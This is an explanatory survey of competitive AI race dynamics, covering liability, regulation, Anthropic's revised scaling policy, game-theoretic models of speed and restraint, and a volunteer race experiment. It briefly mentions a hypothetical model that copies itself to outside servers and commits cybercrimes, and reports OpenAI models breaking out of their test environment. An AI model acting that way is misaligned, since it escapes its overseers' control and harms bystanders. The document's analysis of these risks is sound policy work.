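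This premise is true of only some accidents. Trout classifies accidents by who suffers and how much. When a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the harm is small and falls on someone who can switch to a competitor. An AI coding agent that introduces a bug into a major computer platform could do enormous damage, but much of it would still fall on the customer that chose to use the agent. But if a model under test copied itself to outside servers and committed a series of serious cybercrimes, the victims might never have bought anything from its developer. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable while making a catastrophe more likely.

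### What customers, courts and regulators can correct

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market sooner, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. If that is right, the argument about AI depends heavily on the fourth premise. With strong enough pressure of this kind, a race between AI developers might be no more dangerous than the race to sell a new medicine.

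Markets reward safety when a company and its customers know how safe its product is, and the customers care enough to pay more for safety or buy from someone else. The company must also expect to be in business long enough for its reputation to matter. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI meets these conditions, because even experts struggle to predict how a neural network will fail.

Customers can partly make up for this by watching what goes wrong after a product's release. That works fairly well when failures are common and hurt identifiable users, who notice the harm, know which product caused it and can complain, sue or leave. It works badly for rare disasters, because a product can have an excellent record until one happens. When the harm is spread over millions of people, few individuals have enough at stake to do much about the risk beforehand. If the harm is irreversible, customers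 learn about the risk too late to act on it.

#### Customer demand and reputation

Carmakers' experience shows that safety can sell, though not reliably. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* describes how Ford scaled back a safety campaign, with Henry Ford II reportedly complaining that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." (Robert McNamara was then a Ford executive.) Volvo later built one of the industry's best-known brands on safety. However, Volvo's customers were mostly paying to protect themselves and their families, whereas most of the benefit of lowering catastrophic risk goes to other people.

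In economic theory, competition doesn't always make products less safe. According to Trout's review of the research, companies selling very similar products may even spend too much on safety to take customers from one another. But competition can also discourage safety research even when companies aren't racing. Suppose a research project costs 100 and a safer product earns an extra 1 per customer. The project is profitable for a company with 150 customers, but not for any of three companies with 50 each. If competitors can copy the results for free, each company has even less reason to pay for the research. The evidence on whether this happens in practice is mixed. An early study of pollution control found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more, but later work contradicted it.

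Customers who can't judge a product's safety can partly rely on the company's reputation instead, although Trout reports that this works less well as competition increases. Companies in an industry also share a reputation. An AI accident comparable to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, could set back every developer, including the careful ones. Each developer therefore wants the others to be safe but has to pay for its own precautions. This makes the industry's reputation a kind of public good, and developers can free ride on it.

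#### Liability

Bystanders can't punish a company by taking their business elsewhere, but they may be able to sue. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* for relying mainly on tort law, which makes people compensate those they harm, because it deals directly with the risk that developers impose on others. A developer that expected to pay for all the damage it caused would have a financial reason to prevent it, even if regulators had never thought of that kind of accident.

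A company can lose only what it owns, so the threat of having to pay damages does little to prevent the largest disasters. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate.

Weil's solution is punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident reveals that something much worse could have happened. For example, if an accident showed that a developer had taken a one-in-a-thousand risk of a trillion-dollar disaster, a court could add $1 billion in punitive damages. The developer would then pay for the risk while it was still able to. This depends on smaller accidents happening first, and Weil acknowledges in a post for LawAI that some kinds of catastrophe might come without warning. The post also describes a problem specific to races, which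 is that it wouldn't be feasible or appropriate to hold one laboratory liable for what others do if its progress pushes them into taking more risks.

Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem. A company can insure itself against at most about $20 billion of damage. In 2025 Trout judged that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company could pay that much, but that many start-ups could not. Anthropic has since raised tens of billions of dollars, so it could probably pay too. Trout suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, and concludes that the race itself influences them more. This is only an intuition, and $20 billion is small compared with the disasters Weil has in mind.

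It is also unclear how much existing liability will survive. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes a state bill that would protect frontier developers from liability when their AI kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would need a public safety plan, and would lose the protection only if they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Munis that the law typically holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whether or not they were at fault. The bill would remove liability for the accidents that customers put the least pressure on developers to prevent. OpenAI supported the bill, Anthropic opposed it, and experts thought it was unlikely to pass.

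#### Regulation

Regulators can act before an accident, which matters most when nobody could repair the damage. But Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't measure the risk will be too strict or too lenient, and that AI companies can move to countries with looser rules. Politics is also an obstacle in the United States, where the federal government has actively opposed attempts by individual states to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

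Even so, developers now face some pressure towards safety from outside the race. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Publishing a plan is a much weaker requirement than meeting a fixed safety standard, because a developer can publish a plan to do very little. The fourth premise is more defensible as the claim that outside pressure is too weak.

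Binding minimum standards would deal with the race more directly. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's law, argues that such standards free companies from the pressure to cut corners. The required precautions still take time, but when every developer must take them, a careful one no longer loses its place to a rival that skips them. It could still lose out to developers the rule doesn't cover, such as those in another country.

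### The race to the top

Anthropic has long hoped that competition could improve safety instead of eroding it. Anthropic (2026) describes a "race to the top", in which companies have incentives to strengthen their safeguards. When one company builds a successful product with good safeguards, its rivals find it harder to claim that they can't afford similar ones. Customers, potential employees and legislators may then expect good safeguards from every company.

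There is evidence that AI developers adopt each other's safety practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and 11 companies have now followed Anthropic's example, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Some developers also introduced filters, similar to Anthropic's, meant to block help with biological weapons. The voluntary policies then became a basis for laws in California, New York and Europe, which apply even to developers that would not have volunteered.

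It is hard to say how much of this was due to competition. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that sixteen companies promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, so pressure from governments probably helped. The process was also slow for this industry. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta's policy came 17 months after Anthropic's. The essay accepts that competition leads to some safety improvements, but argues that competition can't ensure that every relevant developer adopts safe enough practices.

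The safety measures that spread most easily were fairly cheap. Anthropic says it was able to introduce its current safeguards on its own and at a reasonable cost, but may not be able to do the same with the stronger ones that future models will need. For example, the research organisation RAND has said that securing a model against the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

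In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy for this reason. It kept its existing safeguards but dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. It will now adopt some stronger safeguards only if other companies do too, or if it has a clear lead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

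The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, taking only as much care as its lead allows. The argument is also convenient for any company that would rather not stop. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, in which case a safety-minded leader's example would lower standards. They welcome Anthropic's new promise to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

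A race to the top could prevail only if outsiders could tell which developers are safe. This is difficult even for the developers. Anthropic admits that in some cases it couldn't tell whether its models had passed the thresholds in its own policy, and that this uncertainty weakened its case for industry-wide action. A developer would also have to lose more by omitting a safeguard than it saved in money and time. That is plausible for a filter that customers and legislators already expect, but much less so for a delay of several months. The safety-minded company would also need to stay near the front while paying for safeguards that its rivals didn't have yet, since few would imitate a company that was losing.

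The least careful developer would also have to adopt the standard before it could build a system capable of causing a catastrophe. Competition is poorly suited to bringing this about, because that developer may have customers who don't care about the risk and investors who want it to catch up. A safer rival could still help indirectly by showing legislators that a safeguard is practical enough to require of every developer.

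## What models say about speed, shared danger and mutual restraint

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, each team decides once how much safety to give up and cannot respond to the others. Economists published several richer models in 2026. Some follow the race over time, so that going slower leaves longer for safety research, and some let developers watch each other and react. The economists agree that rivals can end up going faster than they would like, but disagree about whether developers could slow down without a rule forcing them to.

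### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing developers with the same three under a common rule that limits them all. The race covers the same period as Gan's work on compute, from automated coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest.

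The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. It rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research removes about 64% of the hazard at every later level of capability. A developer that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer there, exposed to the dangers of the models it already has. Slowing down helps only if the added knowledge reduces the risk by more than the extra time increases it, as it does with Gan's numbers.

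A developer's payoff is the product of three things:

(chance that nobody causes a catastrophe) × (discount for finishing later) × (B + Π × chance of winning)

Here B is what the company is worth whether or not it wins, and Π is the prize for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any developer reduces everyone's payoff to zero. Finishing early makes winning more likely but not certain. A developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

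Now suppose that one of N developers considers finishing a month later. Let V be the amount by which the total hazard of the race would fall if every developer finished a month later. The developer compares three effects, each of them a proportional change in its own payoff:

- The total hazard falls by only V/N, because the developer is responsible for one Nth of it.
- The delay costs r, the monthly discount rate.
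- The delay also lowers its chance of winning. If the developers are level, this costs κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The developer accepts the month if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule makes everyone finish a month later. The hazard falls by the full V, and nobody's odds of winning change, because those odds depend only on differences in arrival dates. The condition is therefore V ≥ r.

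Gan's baseline has N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The threshold in a race is therefore 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. Both thresholds are amounts of total hazard, not percentage points of probability. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a month's delay would be worthwhile under a common rule if it lowered the chance to 74.9%. A racing developer would accept its share of a month's delay by all developers only if the delay lowered the chance to about 73%.

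The difference has a large effect on the race:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of just 0.06% is still enough to finish, because compute doubles every six months in the model, giving each developer about 2,900 times its initial compute after 69 months. But it is doubtful whether anyone would pay for that much growth while using almost none of it to build better models.

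These inputs are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on judgement. The 50% research share is an assumption, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would pick that share. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest for the prize would have to be to explain a race at this speed, and what would happen if the contest went away, but it doesn't predict that developers will race this fast.

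### How much of the speed comes from the prize

The race differs from the common rule for two reasons. The contest rewards a developer for beating its rivals, and each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds (the hazard externality).

If the prize went to a random developer regardless of arrival dates, the contest would no longer reward speed. Developers would cut their research share to 0.33%, the race would last 55 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. Removing the contest would therefore close 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%. If developers still competed for the prize but each counted all of the hazard it added, their research share would fall to 3.1% and the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Removing the contest after that would close only the remaining 39% of the gap, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how much of the problem the contest causes.

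The order matters so much because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard needs only a third as much incentive to speed up. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap.

The result also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when Gan removes it second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality is the slightly larger cause. The threshold for accepting a month of delay in a race falls to 1.7%, which is about seven times the threshold under a common rule, instead of 33 times. The gap is also smaller, with a common rule lowering the chance of catastrophe from 25% to about 4%.

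If the danger from a race at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers choose a 50% research share, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would make them go faster than that. Many AI researchers would put the danger in this range, since surveys cited by Gan report medians of 5% to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask about a race at full speed, which should be more dangerous than the future in general. Still, if the danger is only a few percent, Gan's figures don't support the conclusion that the prize is the main cause of racing.

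Different policies address the two forces. Sharing the winnings, as in the pledge that Bova and colleagues studied, weakens the contest, while liability acts on the externality. In Gan's baseline, either remedy would help a lot if it worked perfectly, but removing only the externality would still leave developers much less careful than they would be under a common rule.

Catastrophe would also be less likely if a small lead did less to decide the winner. If a month's head start improved the odds of winning half as much as in the baseline calibration, racing developers would put only 8% of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it improved the odds twice as much, they would stop serving customers altogether, and the chance would be 81%. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead improves the odds in the real industry, so this is one of the weakest parts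 of the calibration.

### Slowing down alone

Suppose one of the three developers adopts the research share that a common rule would set, 0.06%, and the other two respond as they like. The other two cut their shares only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. With milder restraint, the fraction is only slightly higher. A developer that cuts its research share to 10% on its own achieves 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone.

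Most of the benefit comes from the careful developer adding less to the hazard itself. If its rivals had not responded, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61%, so their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points. In Gan's model, rivals in a level race respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is large compared with the rest of the company's value. If the prize is comparatively small, they speed up. The baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

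Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about leading by example. They model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, a firm in the model that credibly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. A statement of good intentions isn't enough. Even if rivals do respond this way, Gan's figures imply that the response could be too small to replace a common rule.

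### Publishing everything

Gan finds one other arrangement that slows developers to the pace of the common rule. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, all would share a single frontier, so none could get ahead and there would be no contest. The externality would also disappear. If one of the three developers sped up its research, it would bring forward everyone's arrival by a third as much as if all three had sped up, and would add a third as much hazard. Each developer would therefore weigh the hazard against the time saved just as the industry as a whole would.

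This is an unusual argument for openness, because people more often worry that publishing AI research will speed up the race. It depends on developers publishing everything immediately. A developer that published its findings six months late would keep a six-month head start, which in Gan's baseline multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.6. Releasing an AI system's weights would also fall well short of that, since a developer can do so long after training and keep its methods secret. Research outside the shared frontier would again give developers a private reason to hurry. Foreign developers could also use the published findings without publishing their own.

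Gan's model considers the danger that developers lose control of their own AI, but it leaves out misuse. Publishing all findings would also give them to people who want to attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, so complete openness could do harm even if it ended the race.

### Better safety research and faster racing

Making safety research more productive lowers the danger at any given speed, but it also changes the speed that developers choose. In Gan's model, if each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge and racing developers kept their research share at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. With larger improvements in productivity, up to twice the baseline, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

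When safety research has already removed much of the hazard, another month of delay can remove less, so a developer is less willing to wait. Economists call this a rebound effect. Similarly, people may drive further when they own a more efficient car.

The rebound is a poor reason to oppose safety research, since at least about two thirds of the gain remains. In the model, less productive safety research also makes developers race harder, because a month of waiting then adds too little safety to be worth it. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, developers put 95% of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89%.

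Requiring more safety research has a similar effect. If a rule raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, developers would put all their remaining compute into capability research, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, or to 4% if there were also a common rule on speed.

Gan's earlier work on compute gives a better result for a single developer whose speed is taken as given. In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The model assumes that a regulator chooses how the developer divides its compute. The result shows that a developer could avoid some of the danger without slowing down, but not that rivals would choose to do so.

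### When firms can respond to each other

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and stick to it. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, anywhere between a complete pause and a maximum of 1. It examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and the hazard never falls as the firm moves further above the threshold. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying at the threshold together as it rises.

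Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. Profits grow at a rate of α − β if both firms race and g(α − β) if both pace. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to profit growth, and both firms prefer it to pacing together if the hazard is lower than that amount.

A second comparison applies to a firm with a small lead that expects its rival to race whatever happens. If the leader keeps to the threshold for a while, there is no danger until the rival passes it, but the leader loses (1 − g)α of its own growth in the meantime. It gains from slowing down, even briefly, only if the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α.

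The two comparisons divide the possibilities into three regions. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, with a discount rate of 3. If the hazard is the same however far the leader is above the threshold, the dividing lines are at 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard above the threshold | Value to each firm if both race | Value to each firm if both pace | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
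| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

The values are multiples of a firm's current profit. The time units are arbitrary, so the hazards can't be converted directly into rates per month or year.

When risk is low, each firm can do better by racing, so neither can rely on the other to pace. This is worse than a prisoner's dilemma in that both firms earn more when both race, so they would choose to race even if they could make a binding agreement. Everyone else might want them to slow down, but the firms count only their own lost profits. An agreement between them can't fix this unless someone makes them count the harm to outsiders.

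At intermediate risk, the firms face the coordination game from the second payoff table, and both prefer the outcome in which they pace. When two firms are level, neither can end a race alone, because the danger depends on the more advanced firm and continues if only one of them slows down. A firm with a small lead could wait at the threshold for its rival to catch up, hoping that they would then pace together. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. In one example with intermediate risk, waiting for a rival that keeps racing gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start.

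Some developers describe their position this way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

High risk makes permanent racing unsustainable, because the leader gains more from even a temporary pause than it loses in growth. A more dangerous technology is easier to control because a disaster would harm the firms so much that each has its own motive to avoid it and knows that the other does too.

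If the firms are already far beyond the safety threshold, safety would take so long to catch up that the leader keeps racing, even when mutual restraint would have been possible from a safer starting point. Firms that discover the danger late may therefore have missed their chance to slow down together.

Faster safety progress favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in Gan's it led developers to speed up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms face no danger while they stay on the threshold, so a faster-rising threshold lets a careful firm grow faster and leaves less to gain by racing. In Gan's model no speed is completely safe, and better safety knowledge reduces the danger of racing as well as of going slowly. Which effect is stronger in reality may depend on whether safety research produces a clear standard that developers can stay within or just makes everything somewhat safer. Even in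 Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can remain stuck in a race when safety progresses almost as fast as capability can.

### Hidden models

A developer's most capable model may exist for months before anyone outside knows about it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm can race during the lag without its rival noticing, and by the time the rival responds, the firm has a lead it can keep.

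The lag before a rival notices that a firm has broken away from pacing matters only at intermediate levels of risk. When risk is low, firms can't sustain pacing even with a very short lag, and when risk is high enough, they can sustain it however long the lag is. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40. Breaking away would be worth only 0.34 if a rival noticed immediately, because both firms would then race. Breaking away is worth more the longer the firm can hide it, and once the lag exceeds about 0.6 units of time, it is worth more than pacing.

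Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. The case for this may be stronger than in their model, where a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment show that real systems can be dangerous while still hidden.

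### Does it help to know about rivals?

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing rivals' capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder. These results are compatible because the models differ in how developers can respond to what they learn about each other. In the earlier model, teams decide only once, so they can use what they learn to cut safety but not to reward a rival for being careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rival is doing while they can still respond, so each has a reason to hold back as long as the other does.

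*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) shows that the earlier result also depends on how decisive a small lead is. In its model, luck plays a part, so the highest score no longer guarantees victory. Developers that learn they are close together still cut safety to get ahead, but those that learn they are far apart compete less. When a small lead almost guarantees victory, the increase in danger among close rivals is the stronger effect, and public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own. When the outcome is less certain, public knowledge is often safer. In Gan's baseline, a developer with a year's lead over two rivals still has a 45% chance of losing, so that contest is far from the extreme case in which information did the most harm.

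In some models, any developer can cause a disaster, not only the winner. The more the losers' carelessness contributes to the danger, the riskier the race becomes. Developers that are behind tend to take more risks, and each developer can free ride on the precautions of the others.

More transparency isn't always better, even when firms can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can each stop permanently. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends when both have stopped, and they keep earning money from what they have built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither pushes the technology past a certain point. If they find out too slowly, each may keep racing forever because the other does, and disaster is then certain. A firm that stopped first would lose ground to its rival, and the danger would continue until the rival found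 out.

In the next version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, whatever happens. If trust is very low, both race until disaster, while if it is high, rational firms almost always stop. With intermediate trust, they may agree to stop at the same moment, but better monitoring can undermine that agreement. A firm that will quickly find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going until it has confirmation, and if both do this, neither stops.

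In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. They can still agree to stop together, because the payoff if both stop is more than eight times as large as the payoff from racing forever. This agreement no longer works if the average time it takes to detect a stop falls below about 2.3 units. But stopping first and trusting the rival to follow is worthwhile only if detection takes less than about 0.6 units. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse than either poor or excellent monitoring would. This probably matters most for permanent halts, because a firm that stops first cannot change its mind, while firms that have only slowed down can speed up again if a rival cheats.

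### More developers and more expensive compute

In Gan's baseline, adding competitors makes each developer less careful. The threshold for accepting a month of delay is 5.0% with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Over the same range, research shares rise from 11% to 50% to 95%, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. With each extra developer, the others have one more rival to take the prize from, and each considers a smaller part of the total hazard.

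For these figures, Gan assumes that adding developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard at any given research share. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, each developer's expected prize eventually becomes too small to justify more speed, and research shares can fall. Total hazard still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because more developers are contributing to it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing an industry among more firms raises the danger. They assume that total resources are fixed and find that more competition shifts them from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. This could explain how the head of a company can keep building AI while sincerely warning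 about it and asking for regulation.

One of the same economists had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In Polborn's (2025) model, the main danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more reduces recklessness. Whether the competitors can sustain a given level of activity depends only on the most reckless of them. Theory alone is therefore a risky basis for merging companies to make AI safer, although going from several developers to one would end the race in any of these models.

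Limiting firms' resources can also make AGI more dangerous. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. But if there are few enough firms that they expect to gain from AGI, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to make AGI less dangerous when it arrives. With more firms than that, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, so the case for restricting compute is strongest when many firms compete. UChicago Harris reports that the economists see a case for limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

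In 2023, economists studied a version of this by asking what would happen if compute became more expensive. They found that when developers are alike, a higher price makes them safer only if extra compute improves performance faster than it improves safety; otherwise, it harms safety more than performance. The economists also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer could make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, but that subsidising a developer only slightly more cautious than its rivals could increase the danger. These results came before the models with calendars and monitoring, and they concern spending rather than the time developers might use to wait for safety research.

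### Where the models disagree

The models differ most on whether developers need a binding rule. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to go slowly would fail, because each developer would gain by speeding up while the others kept their word. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep such a pledge when the danger is great enough, because a firm that breaks it knows its rival will race too. Gan acknowledges that developers able to respond to each other might behave differently. The case for a binding rule is therefore strongest where cheating is hard to detect or a lead is hard to reverse.

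*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a more pessimistic possibility, in which two countries race however terrible a catastrophe would be. Each country suffers the same harm no matter who causes the disaster, so the harm doesn't affect its choice between moving first and letting its rival do so. This holds if the rival is certain to go ahead. If one country's restraint can persuade the other to wait, the harm does affect the choice, because restraint can prevent the disaster. Models that assume equally severe catastrophes can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether fear of one leads to restraint.

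The models also differ on which developers create the danger. Gan adds up the hazards from all developers, so one that slows down alone still lowers the total. Fudenberg and Koh count only the most advanced firm, so a trailing firm can race to catch up without adding to the danger. Their assumption suits a disaster that happens when AI first reaches a critical level of capability. Gan's is better suited to accidents that could begin at any frontier company, and it implies that a single developer's caution does more to reduce the danger.

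All of these models of delay assume that AI becomes safer with time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, and *Strategic Preemption* also takes the rate of safety learning as given. If safety knowledge didn't accumulate at all in Gan's model, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not delay anything. The real rate of safety learning is uncertain. Some safety problems may be impossible to study before more capable models exist, in which case a long pause would achieve less than slow development over the same period.

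The length of the race matters for a similar reason. Gan's baseline fails if a race at full speed would take less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes a 50% research share the best choice. Each month carries so much danger that going faster avoids a lot of exposure to it. If a month's lead is worth as much as in the baseline, developers instead put everything they can into capability research.

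Finally, the developers in Gan's model and the firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models know how large the danger is and agree about it, whereas real developers are uncertain and disagree. A developer that thinks the risk is high may be in a coordination game while its rival, seeing little risk, simply prefers to race. Better monitoring wouldn't get both to slow down, since it would only confirm to the cautious developer that its rival was racing. Evidence that raised the rival's estimate of the danger could help more, and so could a penalty large enough to make the rival slow down whatever it believed.

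## What developers and test subjects do under competition

Most formal models of an AI race predict that close rivals will take less care than they would if they could all slow down together. Researchers can test parts of this prediction on volunteers, look for signs of it in what AI companies write and do, or study competition in industries with better data.

### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked pairs of volunteers to play companies racing to develop a technology. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Each round also paid a player a small amount, in units worth two pence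 each:

| | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. Winners and tied players, but not losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the player's choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

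These rules make it very tempting to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player takes the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, the chance of a setback is then only 10%, so that player can expect about 99 units, while the other gets 8.6. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect only about 7 units each.

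Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, but the results supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but after the first round both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected people who took bigger gambles in a separate task to choose Unsafe more often, but found no link between the two.

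The 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This is weak evidence that lower risk made people less careful, because the groups played at different times and differed in makeup. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe is not statistically significant in the analysis that accounts for players' characteristics and the link between partners.

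The main findings come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds of the player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, this raises the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to 70%. In a more detailed model, the figure is about 65% for a player in a pair that had both been Safe.

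Even this result is weaker in the preregistered analysis, which allows each pair to have its own general level of recklessness. The comparable figure there is only 57%, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs, although early copying could also have produced those differences.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker still, despite the study's title. A player falls one step behind when a rival is Unsafe for two rounds while the player is Safe. In one model, being a step further behind raised the chance of an Unsafe choice from 50% to about 57%, but only when both players had just been Safe. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the model left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just been Unsafe, the estimated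 effect was in the opposite direction.

This experiment can show how people respond to a rival during a race, but not whether competition made them less careful, because nobody developed the technology without a rival. It also leaves out shared danger, since one player's setback harmed no one else. Real developers have more reason to fear each other's accidents, but they can also do much more harm to outsiders. Volunteers playing for a few pounds may behave differently from executives with billions of dollars at stake.

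### The evolutionary model behind the experiment

The game in the experiment comes from an older model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more instead of calculating the best one. Some developers in the model are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

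An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything developers earn along the way. If the prize is worth 1 for each round a safe developer needs to finish, the average payoffs per round are roughly as follows:

- Two safe developers share the prize and get 1/2 each.
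- Two unsafe developers finish sooner but may suffer a setback, so they get s(1 − p)/2 each.
- An unsafe developer with a safe rival gets s(1 − p), and the safe one gets nothing.

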